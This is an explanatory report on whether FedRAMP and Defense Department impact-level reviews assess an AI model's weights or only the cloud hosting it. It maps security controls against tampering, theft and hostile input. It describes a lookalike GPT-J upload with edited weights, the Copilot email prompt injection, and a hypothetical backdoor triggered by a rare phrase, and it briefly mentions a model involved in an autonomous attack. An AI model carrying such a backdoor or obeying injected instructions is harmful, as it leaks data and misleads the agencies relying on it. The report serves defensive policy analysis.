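# Do FedRAMP and the Defense Department's Impact Levels Assess the AI Model or Only the Cloud That Hosts It?

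## How the US government approves cloud services that run AI models

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's common security review for commercial cloud services. It assesses a service once, and many agencies then reuse the result. The Defense Department starts with FedRAMP's findings and adds its own review, which assigns each service an impact level according to the sensitivity of the data it may hold. Federal employees use commercial chatbots and AI search tools through the cloud, so an AI product normally has to pass one or both reviews before an agency can put sensitive data into it.

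FedRAMP dates from 2011, when the government mainly wanted a safe way to rent computing power. Congress wrote the program into law in 2022 and placed it in the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. The White House budget office then reset the program's rules in Young's memorandum *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024). By then, agencies had reused FedRAMP approvals hundreds of times, across more than 300 services.

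Unlike rented servers alone, an AI service includes a model. The model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training that shape its answer to every question a user types. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and altering them can change its behavior. A cloud review clearly covers the servers, networks and staff around the weights, but it is harder to tell how much it establishes about the weights themselves.

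### From graded data to a signed approval

A review starts with the data the service will handle. Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI assistant to summarize case files. Under the federal standard FIPS 199, the agency rates the harm that would follow if the files leaked, if someone altered them, or if staff could not access them. The rating is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm.

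The grade determines which security controls apply from SP 800-53, a catalogue maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control is a safeguard, such as a limit on who may hold administrator rights or a check that nobody has changed software since its release. Higher grades require more controls and stricter settings.

The cloud provider then hires an independent assessor from the firms that FedRAMP recognizes. The assessor examines the provider's evidence and tests whether the controls work. FedRAMP reviews the results, certifies the service if it meets the requirements, and lists it in a public Marketplace. Young also allows for "red team" exercises, in which specialists attack the service as an adversary would, but does not require them.

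In the last step, an agency official reads the package of evidence and signs an authorization to operate (ATO), which accepts the risk of running a particular system with particular data. FedRAMP also called its own outcome an "authorization" until 2026, when it switched to "certification" to end confusion with the ATO, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*. Schellman, a firm that carries out these assessments, stresses that FedRAMP accepts no risk on the government's behalf. It certifies that a standard assessment took place, and every agency still has to make its own decision.

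In practice, agencies rely heavily on FedRAMP's work in making that decision. If a service holds FedRAMP approval at a given grade, the law requires an agency to presume that the documented security assessment is adequate for its own ATO at that grade or below. According to Young, an agency can overcome this presumption either by showing a "demonstrable need" for more security than the package reflects or by finding the package "wholly or substantially deficient". An agency that issues a new authorization after extra work must record why it found the old package inadequate.

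This presumption of adequacy applies only to the assessment that the package documents. If no assessor examined the model, the package contains no finding about the model to presume adequate. An official working to a deadline may see that a service is certified without noticing whether the assessment covered the model.

Certification also has to keep up with a changing product. Under the 2026 rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine summarizes them, a provider files a report every quarter and sorts its own significant changes into three categories:

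- A "routine recurring" change needs no notice to anyone.
- An "adaptive" change, one that brings no substantial new risk, needs a notice within ten business days after the provider finishes it.
- A "transformative" change needs 30 business days' warning before the work starts, with further notices before and after.

AI developers replace their models often, sometimes several times a year. The provider initially decides whether a new model counts as an adaptive or a transformative change. It tells agencies about an adaptive change once the model is already running, but it tells them about a transformative change more than a month ahead, and they can object.

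The provider must send a first report of a security incident by a deadline that ranges from 15 minutes, for serious incidents in the most sensitive systems, to one business day, for minor ones in the least sensitive. This requirement covers incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. FedRAMP (2026) defines that data as what an agency or its authorized users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service.

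### Rev5, 20x and the four Classes

FedRAMP now offers two types of certification. The older one, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53 and relies mainly on documented plans, in which the provider explains how it meets the requirements of each control. The newer one, 20x, relies mainly on measured outcomes. Providers demonstrate what FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators, and from January 2027 an independent assessor must check every indicator each year, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

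A Rev5 applicant has traditionally needed a federal agency to sponsor it, whereas a 20x applicant applies directly to FedRAMP. Applying directly removes a large obstacle for a young AI company that has no government customers yet.

FedRAMP does mention AI in its definitions of evidence. It defines "deterministic telemetry" as factual, reproducible data about the state of a system, and bars providers from using generative AI to produce it. This rule restricts how a provider proves its security, not whether the product it sells can be a generative model.

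Each certification, of either type, belongs to a Class. The old scheme had three levels, Low, Moderate and High, taken over from the FIPS 199 grades. The new one has four:

- Class A is new, an entry level for providers that mean to go higher.
- Class B lies closest to the old Low.
- Class C lies closest to the old Moderate, and is the most common in the Marketplace.
- Class D lies closest to the old High.

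FedRAMP describes the Classes as categories of assurance, rising from minimal at Class A to significant at Class D. Schellman warns against reading them as security ratings or as the old levels under new names. The rough equivalence to the old levels is still useful. Young ties the presumption of adequacy to the FIPS 199 grades, so an agency with moderate-grade data needs to know that Class C is its nearest match.

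All this sits in a single rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP released in late June. The rules bind different providers at different times. The main dates come from the program's announcement, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), and from the rules themselves:

- On July 4, 2026 the rules took effect for new 20x certifications. FedRAMP opened applications for Class A on August 3 and for Classes B and C on August 31.
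- On January 1, 2027 they become mandatory for everyone, including services with older Rev5 certifications. For 20x, FedRAMP (2026) ends the grace period at the first independent assessment that starts after that date.
- On June 11, 2027 FedRAMP stops taking applications for new Rev5 certifications.
- FedRAMP expects to support the rules through December 31, 2028, according to the preview edition of FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026).

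There is no 20x route yet to Class D, the highest Class, which covers the most sensitive civilian data. FedRAMP (2026) did not release draft requirements for a Class D pilot for comment until October 15, 2026. For now, a provider that wants Class D must take the older, document-based route, and it has until June to apply.

### Impact levels in the Defense Department

The Defense Department requires more than FedRAMP does and grades services on a separate scale, with levels IL2, IL4, IL5 and IL6. An earlier version had six levels, but the department merged the first into the second and the third into the fourth. Only the Defense Department uses these levels, so a service can hold both FedRAMP Class C and an IL4 approval, but "FedRAMP IL4" does not exist.

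The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks, sets the requirements in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (January 2025). This edition predates 20x and uses FedRAMP's old names, Moderate and High.

| Level | Data it may hold | FedRAMP baseline | What the Defense Department adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | Moderate or High | No further assessment of controls |
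| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Moderate or High | Defense-specific controls, extra controls for certain kinds of data, background checks on staff |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | High | As for IL4 with stricter requirements, plus a further set of controls for national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | High | As for national security systems at IL5, plus controls for classified data, separate infrastructure and access over the department's Secret network |

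In the table, controlled unclassified information means material that is not classified but that a law or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard, such as many personnel, medical and engineering records. National security systems are those used for intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, military command, or weapons.

The Defense Department's additions to FedRAMP are called FedRAMP+. One vendor's white paper, Armis' *Understanding DISA's 2025 IL4/IL5 Changes* (2026), puts the resulting totals at 345 controls for IL4 on the Moderate baseline, 430 for IL4 on the High baseline, and 588 for a national security system at IL5.

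At IL2, a service with FedRAMP approval at Moderate or High needs no separate letter from the Defense Department, although DISA can withdraw this privilege if the service becomes too risky. From IL4 upward, a part of the department must sponsor the service. An independent assessor checks the extra requirements, DISA's own assessors validate the report and write up the overall risk, and DISA's authorizing official decides whether to grant a provisional authorization.

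"Provisional" means that the approval is a foundation for someone else's. The military unit that wants to use the service still needs an ATO from its own official, who weighs the specific mission and the specific data. (For a component such as an AI model that a unit builds into its own system, the department also has a lighter process, Assess Only, which ends without an authorization.)

DISA grants a provisional authorization to a specific service, not to the company as a whole. A software company that runs its product on another provider's approved cloud inherits that cloud's controls but still needs its own assessment, because the application must meet many of the same requirements. An AI start-up that hosts its chatbot in an IL5 data center therefore needs a separate assessment before it can call the chatbot IL5.

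The boundary between IL4 and IL5 in the table may have changed. In the January 2025 guide, IL5 covers unclassified national security systems, which must use it, and other CUI whose owner judges IL4 too weak. Armis reports that DISA removed the second group in July 2025, so a system without a formal national-security designation now belongs at IL4 however sensitive its contents. But DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025), a companion guide for military customers published on August 13, 2025, still includes in IL5 any CUI that its owner believes requires "a higher level of protection."

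The older sentence may be left over from an incomplete revision, and Armis gives exact version numbers and dates for the change. But Armis also sells a service to customers at IL4, and the narrower reading of IL5 expands that market. National security systems need IL5 or higher under either reading. For other sensitive data, the change has been reported but not confirmed, so a buyer would do well to ask DISA.

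### Where the weights go

The reviews cover only part of a model's life cycle, and tracing the model file is the easiest way to see which part. Google's Gemini is a simple example because Google both trains the model and runs the cloud.

Developers train a model on a large cluster of specialized processors. During training, they regularly save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's weights, so that a hardware failure does not erase months of work. Engineers then refine the model, test several versions and choose one to release. By then, copies of the weights may be in the cluster's storage, in backups, and on the systems where teams test and refine the model.

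The developer next copies the chosen version to commercial data centers, sometimes to partner companies' clouds, and to the part of a cloud set aside for government work, all of which will serve it. The government part can share data centers with the public cloud. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* describes Assured Workloads, which Defense customers must use at IL4 and IL5. It runs in the same data centers as Google's public cloud and relies on software to keep government workloads apart, hold their data in the United States, and limit technical support to vetted staff there. At IL6, however, DISA requires the whole infrastructure to be dedicated and separate.

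The model's weights are kept in storage inside the government environment, and each group of processors that answers requests loads a working copy into memory. Agency users send prompts and documents and receive text, but they do not receive a copy of the weights.

The cloud reviews cover the packaged service that agencies buy, including its storage, servers, networks, administrators and login system. The training cluster, the checkpoints and the commercial copies all come earlier in the process. FedRAMP's scope rule determines whether the assessment includes any of these, and people interpret its wording differently.

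Assessment is more complicated when a service relies on several companies. A search product may send its questions to a model that another firm trained, running on a third firm's servers. Since November 2, 2026, the FedRAMP Marketplace has shown the third-party resources within each service's assessment scope and how the service uses them, and it lists FedRAMP-certified resources separately. Agencies can now at least see which outside suppliers a provider has declared.

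### Three kinds of model-level compromise

These reviews were designed mainly to guard against a breach of the hosting cloud. The model can go wrong in three other ways, each of which belongs to a different step in the approval process.

**Model integrity** fails when the weights are not what the developer meant to ship, either because someone planted a behavior during training or because someone changed the file later. The French company Mithril Security demonstrated the second kind of failure in July 2023. It edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, a freely available model, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to a popular download site under a name one letter different from EleutherAI, the real developer. The model answered other questions much as before, and its score on a standard test barely changed.

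Someone could make a change like that at the training cluster, while the model is in transit, or in the government environment. Cloud controls protect most against the last of these. An integrity check can show that the file on the server matches the file that arrived, but it will still pass if someone altered the file before it left the developer.

**Weight theft** is the unauthorized copying of a model's weights, from the developer or anywhere else they are stored. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Many people already held legitimate copies, so the leak did not require breaking into a data center. When a model serves both the public and the government, a thief likewise needs only the least protected copy, which may be outside the environment the assessor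 inspected.

**Adversarial robustness** is a model's ability to keep to its intended behavior when someone designs the input to make it fail. Such input can arrive through channels that are meant to be open, such as email. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that reads a user's mail and files. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak private data. The attacker didn't have to steal a password or break into a server, and the user didn't have to click on anything. The attack also exploited weaknesses in the surrounding software, but it began with the model treating a stranger's text as a command. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customer had suffered from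 it.

### Which AI services hold which status

FedRAMP began prioritizing AI services in August 2025, when it published criteria for moving them up the queue, and it added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the priority list that September. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported on November 3 that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had earned the first full Class C certification under the new 20x rules for its Enterprise and API Platform. According to EconoTimes, the Marketplace listing shows a status date of October 28 and three authorizations. The certification makes the product available to the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture.

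According to Will, the better-known products did not yet have full certification at that date. ChatGPT had a Class C certification and Google's Gemini for Government a Class B, both from the 20x pilot, which predates the Consolidated Rules. A product from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was among the nearly 100 that had entered the process but not finished it. FedRAMP says that services with pilot certifications are already widely used across government, though it lacks the data to show how widely. Since October 21, the Marketplace has marked these services so that buyers can tell a pilot certification from a full one.

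These labels apply to services, and the models inside those services change. In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP approval. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) notes that this came weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that Anthropic likewise added that model to an existing platform. An agency that looks up a product in the Marketplace learns the status of the service, but has to find out separately which model the service is currently running.

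In Defense approvals too, a frontier model reaches an impact level as one feature of an approved cloud. Google Cloud's list of services in scope of its Defense authorizations includes generative AI on Vertex AI, its platform for developers, with Gemini named in brackets. The list runs from databases to video analysis and does not separate IL4 services from IL5 ones, so a military customer would have to confirm Gemini's level with Google. A version of DISA's catalog from around 2024 or 2025 has no entry for Gemini. It lists offerings such as "Google Services IL5" and "Microsoft Azure IL6", each with its level, type of service and a date.

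An executive order of September 29, 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", which matters when searching for these documents. The new term refers to the same technology. Some companies have also adopted it. Perplexity's announcement of its certification promised government users "accurate SI", meaning the search product it had previously sold as AI.

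## The view that existing controls already cover the model

On one view, FedRAMP's rules already require an assessment of the model because the model is a component of the cloud service, like a database. The scope rule covers every component that matters to agency data, and the SP 800-53 catalogue has controls against tampering, theft and hostile input. On this view, an assessor who leaves out the model has made a mistake, and the remedy is better training.

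This view requires no new law or standard, and it would apply to certifications that agencies already rely on. It holds only if the scope rule covers the weights and an assessor can learn something useful by applying the controls to them.

### What the scope rule covers

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include in scope every information resource that is "likely to handle" federal customer data, and every one that is likely to affect whether that data stays confidential, intact and available (rule MAS-CSO-IIR). These resources make up the offering that FedRAMP certifies.

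FedRAMP's definitions support this view. "Handle" means any possible action taken with information, including processing and using it. An "information resource" can be hardware, software, code, a policy or an employee. "Likely" means a reasonable degree of probability in context. A model that summarizes an agency's case files is processing them, so the copy of the weights that serves the agency seems to meet the first test easily.

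The second test is less straightforward. Suppose someone has altered the model so that it leaves one kind of claim out of its summaries. The case files on the server are intact, and only the summary is wrong. Federal customer data is only what the agency supplies, so a false summary does not clearly damage it, at least until a user saves the summary back into the service. (A model that can edit files or send messages could damage or leak the agency's data directly, and would meet the test more easily.)

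FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), an earlier draft of the rules, protected "federal information", a White House term that includes information created "by or for the federal government". An answer that a model writes for an agency fits that phrase well. The final rules protect only federal customer data. This change applies to all cloud services, but it weakens the argument that the assessment must protect a model's output itself.

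Someone could also argue that the second test covers the training cluster, because an intruder there could alter the weights, which could later affect agency data. The 2025 draft limited the scope to resources that the provider and its offering managed, and the final rule has no such limit. However, FedRAMP says the rule should help providers draw the scope "narrowly enough to avoid unnecessary review", and the argument for including the training cluster would also bring in the factory that made the processors. A provider that included the deployed weights but left out its training cluster would have a reasonable defense.

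The provider makes these choices first, and an assessor starts from the scope the provider sets. Under FedRAMP's notes to the rule, the provider determines and maintains all aspects of the offering and documents them in its certification package. Schellman describes the 2026 rules as "handing scoping authority" to the provider after years without a consensus on where to draw the boundary. The provider must still follow the rule, and FedRAMP makes the final assessment.

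FedRAMP does not cover software that a provider delivers for installation on an agency's own systems, outside a shared-responsibility arrangement, because such software is not a cloud service. An agency that downloads a model's weights to its own servers therefore gets no FedRAMP finding about the weights.

### When another company supplies the model

Many AI products use a model that another company trained. For these products, the view relies on a second rule, MAS-CSO-TPR, which covers third-party resources that meet either test. The provider must document how and why it uses the resource, how it configures it, and which mitigations and compensating controls reduce the potential impact on federal customer data.

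A provider that follows this rule cannot leave a supplier's model out of its package. But the rule requires a written description, which an assessor can check without testing the model. The 2025 draft was stricter about suppliers without FedRAMP approval, because it put in scope every aspect of their service that met either test. For suppliers with approval, the draft covered only how the provider configured and used their service.

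The final rule does not repeat that distinction. A defender of the view can argue that the distinction is unnecessary because MAS-CSO-IIR already covers "all information resources" that meet either test, whoever owns them. But FedRAMP defines a third-party resource as one that is "not entirely included" in the assessment scope, which implies that part of it can be left out. The text is consistent with a full assessment of a supplier's model, a partial assessment, or only a description.

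An official reading the package should also watch for supplements. A provider may add material about things outside the certified offering if it marks that material and keeps it separate. The package could therefore include a developer's own report on its model's safety tests, even though FedRAMP has not certified anything in that report.

### What each control would show about the weights

Even if the provider puts the weights in scope, not every control applies, because the catalogue contains many more controls than any baseline selects. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* shows which Classes include each control. The table lists the eight controls that bear most directly on a weights file. A "hash" is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

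| Control | Rev5 Classes | What an assessor checks on an ordinary server | What the same check would show about weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7, integrity checking | C, D | Whether tools detect unauthorized changes to chosen files | Whether the file has changed since the provider recorded its hash |
| CM-14, signed components | D | Whether the system blocks software that lacks an approved signature | Whether the holder of an approved signing key signed the file |
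| SR-4, provenance | None | Whether records trace a component back through its suppliers | Where the file came from and who had custody of it |
| SR-11, component authenticity | B, C, D | Whether staff have procedures to keep out counterfeit parts | Whether the file is the named developer's product or an imitation |
| SC-28, protection at rest | B, C, D | Whether the provider encrypts stored data | Whether someone who took the disk could read the weights |
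| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | B, C, D | Whether scanners find known flaws and unsafe settings | Whether the software that runs the weights has known flaws |
| CA-8, penetration testing | B, C, D | Whether hired attackers can break in | Whether they can reach the file, and how the model handles hostile prompts if they try any |
| SA-11, developer testing | C, D | Whether the developer has a test plan, results and records of fixes | How the model did on the tests its developer chose |

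Seven of the eight controls are in the Class D (old High) baseline. Provenance is missing, which matters a great deal for models.

#### Controls against tampering

SI-7 is the best support for this view. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)* applies the control to "software, firmware, and information", which covers weights whether they count as a program or as data. But the control has a blank for the organization to list the items it will check, and FedRAMP has neither filled it in nor issued guidance on it. A provider can list the operating system's files, leave out the weights, and still have a functioning SI-7 process. The Rev5 baseline for Class B does not include SI-7.

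CM-14 has narrower wording, "software and firmware components", and a provider might argue that weights are neither. FedRAMP also accepts a hash or a self-signed certificate where proper signatures are unavailable. A hash is weaker protection if it comes from the same place as the file, because an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other. 20x does not yet offer Class D, the only class whose nearest Rev5 baseline includes CM-14, so a young AI company taking that route cannot get certified at that level.

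FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)* leaves SR-4 and all its enhancements out of every baseline. One of those enhancements, SR-4(3), is titled "Validate as Genuine and Not Altered", which is almost exactly the check an agency would want for a model. Agencies can add such controls themselves. For example, the Department of Education's *Supply Chain Risk Management* (2024) standard includes SR-4 through the department's own overlay.

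Two controls in the baselines partly cover this gap. FedRAMP's guidance for SR-3, which applies in Classes B to D, requires providers to document the chain of custody so that devices are intact when they enter the service. The guidance concerns hardware, but an assessor could apply the same idea to a model file. SR-9, which applies only in Class D, requires a tamper protection program, and an enhancement extends anti-tamper techniques "throughout the system development life cycle". If the same company trains the model and sells the cloud service, an assessor could reasonably read that phrase to include training. That reading is harder to justify when the provider buys its model from someone else.

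SR-11 focuses on counterfeit parts, but it is also useful for models. A sound authenticity procedure should catch an imitation, such as Mithril Security's lookalike GPT-J upload, before anyone installs it. However, it will accept a compromised file that comes from the developer.

#### Controls against theft

Stored weights can be encrypted at rest like any other file. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection* includes SC-28 and its encryption requirement in Classes B to D, although the provider again names the information it will protect. Someone who steals an encrypted disk cannot read the weights without the key. Encryption at rest gives less protection once the service has decrypted the weights and loaded them into memory, where their security depends on access controls and monitoring.

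All of this protects the copy inside the assessment scope. The developer's other copies get the same protection only if they are in scope too, or if the developer chooses to provide it. (Whether a theft elsewhere would be an incident that agencies hear about depends on a separate FedRAMP definition.)

#### Controls against hostile input

The wording on vulnerability scanning, for example, can be read in two ways. RA-5, in FedRAMP's *Risk Assessment (RA)*, calls for tools that use common standards to list platforms, software flaws and improper configurations. A scanner might find an old version of a web program with a publicly known flaw, and it can do the same for the software that loads a model, but it has no similar list of phrases that will make a particular model misbehave.

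FedRAMP defines a vulnerability much more broadly, to include any attribute of hardware, software or a process that could help defeat the protections around a system's information. It also has a category for vulnerabilities that a payload from the public internet can trigger, even in a component with no direct internet connection. The 2025 email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot fits this description closely. On this reading, a provider that knows its model follows instructions in incoming mail has a vulnerability to manage, just as it would with a faulty web server.

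Penetration testing is the control most likely to find such a problem. NIST's discussion of CA-8, reproduced in grokify's *CA*, links the rules for a test to the techniques that adversaries will probably use. For a chatbot, these include hostile prompts. Classes C and D also require red-team exercises, which the White House memorandum leaves optional. However, the provider decides which systems the testers attack. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing Requirements* interprets the 2026 rules as having no fixed list of attack types. One team may spend a week trying to manipulate the model while another tests only the login page and the network, and both can produce a valid report.

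The catalogue's controls that address hostile input more directly are either missing from the baselines or fit a language model poorly. SI-10, which is in Classes C and D, requires a system to check that inputs are valid. This works well for a date field, where the system can reject anything that isn't a date, but almost any English sentence is a valid prompt, including a malicious one. SI-10(6), a separate enhancement on preventing injections of untrusted data, is not in any baseline.

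Developer testing, which control SA-11 requires, could cover both planted behavior and hostile input. The Department of Education's *System and Services Acquisition Standards* (2025) lists SA-11 for moderate and high systems, or roughly Classes C and D. According to the security company UpGuard's *SA-11*, auditors want to see the assessment plan, the test results and the records of how the developer fixed any flaws. An AI developer can supply all three, but if the plan covers only ordinary software bugs, they give no evidence about the model's behavior.

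### An example: weights altered before delivery

Suppose an intruder gets into an AI developer's storage after a model is trained and changes its weights. The model now recommends approval whenever a document contains a certain rare phrase, but otherwise behaves normally. The developer doesn't notice the change. It hashes, signs and releases the altered file, and the cloud provider loads it into the government environment.

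The developer publishes the hash of the altered weights, because that is the file it had on Wednesday. The provider hashes the delivered file, gets the same value, and correctly concludes that nobody changed the file on the way. Comparing that value with the hash of the intended weights would expose the intruder, but nobody does this.

The controls then give these results:

- **Signed components (CM-14):** pass. The developer's signature is real, and it covers the altered file.
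- **Component authenticity (SR-11):** pass. The file did come from the named developer.
- **Integrity checking (SI-7):** pass, on Thursday and every day after. The provider's reference value is *H(W′)*.
- **Protection at rest (SC-28):** pass. Encryption protects the wrong weights as well as the right ones.
- **Vulnerability scanning (RA-5):** pass, if the serving software is up to date.
- **Penetration testing (CA-8):** pass, if the testers cannot break in. Even testers who attack the model would need to hit on the phrase.
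- **Developer testing (SA-11):** probably pass. Tests from Monday examined the original model, and later ones would catch the change only if they happened to trigger it.

These checks were done properly. They show that the provider received what the developer sent and kept it safe, but not that the developer sent the right file.

Provenance records could help in this case. If the developer had recorded *H(W)* on Monday, and someone had compared it with the hash of Wednesday's release, the values would have differed. SR-4(3) is the natural place to require that comparison, but no FedRAMP baseline includes it. The comparison would still fail if the intruder had tampered with the training data a month earlier, because Monday's hash would already be that of a compromised model. Someone would then have to examine the model itself, and the reliability of the methods for doing so is a separate question.

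If the intruder instead acts on Friday, inside the government environment, the next SI-7 check on the weights finds that their hash no longer matches and raises an alert. The existing controls therefore work much as this view claims for tampering after delivery, provided that someone has put the weights on the list of files to check.

### MITRE's attempt to match controls to AI threats

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, has systematically matched security controls to AI threats. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) starts with the threats in ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It divides an AI system into four parts: its environment, its software platform, the model, and the data used for training and tuning. For each threat, it lists the SP 800-53 controls relevant to each part and describes the risk that would remain.

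The SAFE-AI results support this view. The team identified 100 existing controls that AI may affect, and drew its recommendations from the current catalogue instead of proposing a new one. It expected the assessment process to stay largely the same. SAFE-AI changes three of the seven steps in NIST's process for managing risk: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. The team also defines an AI model as a software program with its algorithms, which would help an assessor who wants to apply CM-14 to weights.

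The existing controls still need to be adapted to AI. Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors who learned on ordinary systems may miss important threats specific to AI. They therefore wrote interview questions for the affected controls and sorted the questions by part of the system, because the same control often needs different guidance when it is applied to a model. They also advise organizations to involve AI specialists and to reconsider how much AI risk they will tolerate.

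The team expects most controls on an AI service to be "hybrid", meaning that the provider meets part of the requirement and the customer's own system meets the rest. Someone has to write down who is responsible for which part, or each side may assume that the other has checked the model.

The controls match some threats much better than others. The team lists 12 controls for protecting the model itself from exposure, the threat closest to weight theft, and these include access limits, audit logs and encryption. It lists only one control, SR-3, for model poisoning, and warns that an attack may go undetected even with vigilant monitoring and testing.

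For models from outside suppliers, the team recommends eight controls, including SR-4. It notes that careful sourcing would not reduce the risk if a trusted supplier had been compromised without knowing it, as happens in the example of the altered weights.

SAFE-AI also draws on the whole catalogue of controls, while a FedRAMP assessor works from a baseline. No baseline includes SR-4 or SI-20, a control SAFE-AI recommends for detecting stolen models through hidden markers. Existing controls could address many AI threats, but a FedRAMP certification does not require all of them.

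### What is left to the assessor

The control-by-control reading applies most directly to Rev5. Many AI companies are taking the 20x route, which uses Key Security Indicators instead. FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk* (2026) contains two indicators, and neither mentions models or weights. The first requires providers to persistently "identify, review, and mitigate potential supply chain risks". A tampered model is such a risk, so an assessor could ask for evidence about it. FedRAMP links this indicator to 12 controls, including integrity checks and developer testing but not SR-4 or SR-11. The second indicator requires automatic monitoring of third-party software for vulnerabilities that originate with the supplier. A provider could satisfy it by tracking published flaws in ordinary software.

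Certification packages could show how providers and assessors read these rules in practice. But providers keep them in secure repositories called trust centers, and no publicly known package lists a weights file among the items checked. Some providers may still list one routinely. An agency with access to a package can check its Security Decision Record, which documents how the provider addresses each requirement and what the assessor found.

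An assessor who notices that the weights are missing from the SI-7 list can suggest adding them. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) allows a provider to ask for and accept an assessor's advice on improving its security, as long as this does not compromise the assessor's objectivity. Insisting on the addition is harder. The assessor can argue that the list makes no sense without the component that processes every agency prompt, but the provider can answer that the control lets it write the list and that it protects the weights in other ways. FedRAMP has not settled the point. In March 2026 it proposed changes to its guidance for five control families, including the one that contains SI-7, and described much of the old guidance as outdated, but the guidance now in force still leaves the SI-7 list to the provider. NIST is planning overlays that would adapt the controls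 to AI.

The rules therefore give an assessor good grounds to examine the deployed copy of the weights, and the controls can show whether someone has changed that copy or could easily steal it. Whether anyone tests the model against hostile prompts depends on the plan that the provider and its testers agree on. The view has little support when it comes to the history of the weights before delivery, because the scope rule does not clearly cover that history and no baseline includes the provenance controls. An agency can reduce the uncertainty by asking the provider whether the weights are on its SI-7 list and whether its penetration testers attacked the model.

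## The view that the agency using the model should assess it

These limits of a shared cloud review would leave no gap if someone else assessed the model, and the obvious candidate is the agency that uses it. On this view, FedRAMP or DISA should certify the platform, which every customer shares, and each agency should assess the model, because the risk depends on how the agency uses it.

Suppose two offices use the same model. A press office has it tidy up drafts that an editor reads before publication, and a benefits office has it decide which claims need closer review. If a stranger can mislead the model with text hidden in a document, the press office gets an odd sentence in a draft, while the benefits office may pay a fraudulent claim. A certifier who doesn't know how either office uses the model cannot say how much resistance to hostile input is enough. The benefits office can judge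 that for its own use, and it also decides whether the model may read email or change a record.

The argument applies well to adversarial robustness but less well to model integrity and weight theft, because a planted behavior is in the model file whichever office uses it, and a stolen copy works the same whatever the agency used the original for. An agency can judge how much either would matter to its work, but it needs evidence held mostly by the developer to find out whether either has happened. The view therefore depends on whether agencies can get that evidence and whether any rule requires them to ask for it.

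### How FedRAMP has kept to the platform

FedRAMP took this position when it first wrote rules for generative AI. In January 2024, in response to President Biden's executive order on AI, it published a draft plan for moving AI services up its queue. The draft, *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), states that "Agencies maintain responsibility for evaluating system functionality". An authorization covered the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data in a system, but did not certify how well the system worked. FedRAMP advised agencies to consult their chief AI officers before deploying generative AI.

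In FedScoop's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP*, Brian Conrad, a former acting director of FedRAMP, compared this with a review of accounting software: "FedRAMP is not evaluating if one plus one equals two." The program checks that federal data inside the system's boundary is secure.

The comparison is harder to apply to a model. When accounting software adds wrongly, the likely cause is a bug. A model's wrong answer may be an ordinary mistake or a behavior that someone planted, and the user can't tell which from the answer. If FedRAMP treats all of a model's answers as functionality, the agency must deal with some security failures as well as the ordinary mistakes.

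The draft framework asked AI companies for their models' scores on a relevant benchmark. After more than 200 public comments, FedRAMP dropped this from the final version in June 2024. GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) explains that companies would instead supply model cards, in which developers describe a model's intended uses and limitations. FedRAMP conceded that benchmarks would soon be out of date, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP finalizes emerging technology prioritization framework*. Federal News Network's *FedRAMP finalizes ‘fast pass’ approval process for AI tools* reports that commenters wanted to know how the benchmarks related to each agency's own uses.

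FedRAMP collected the cards to check that a product was the type of AI its maker advertised and "not to assess the performance of the AI capability" (quoted in Nextgov's *FedRAMP unveils new framework for prioritizing emerging tech*). The cards were for agencies to read. *Federal Framework Prioritizes Emerging Tech for Government Use* (Wodecki, 2024) quotes FedRAMP's hope that the cards would describe the training data, how recent it was, and any "limitations, biases or risks" in the product.

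FedRAMP then ranked eligible products by demand. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) gave a company one point for each current federal customer, half a point for each indirect customer and a quarter point for each potential customer. A company needed three points, which it could reach with one current customer, two indirect customers and four potential customers. None of the points depended on how secure the model was. A prioritized product still had to pass the normal cloud assessment, but it reached that assessment sooner.

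The government eliminated the short-lived framework after President Trump rescinded the Biden order, and AI companies went back to the ordinary queue. Around that time, a spokesperson for the General Services Administration (GSA) told FedScoop that FedRAMP protects federal information even after a system has "tokenized, quantized, or otherwise processed" it. That would cover agency data that a model has converted into its own internal form, but not the model itself.

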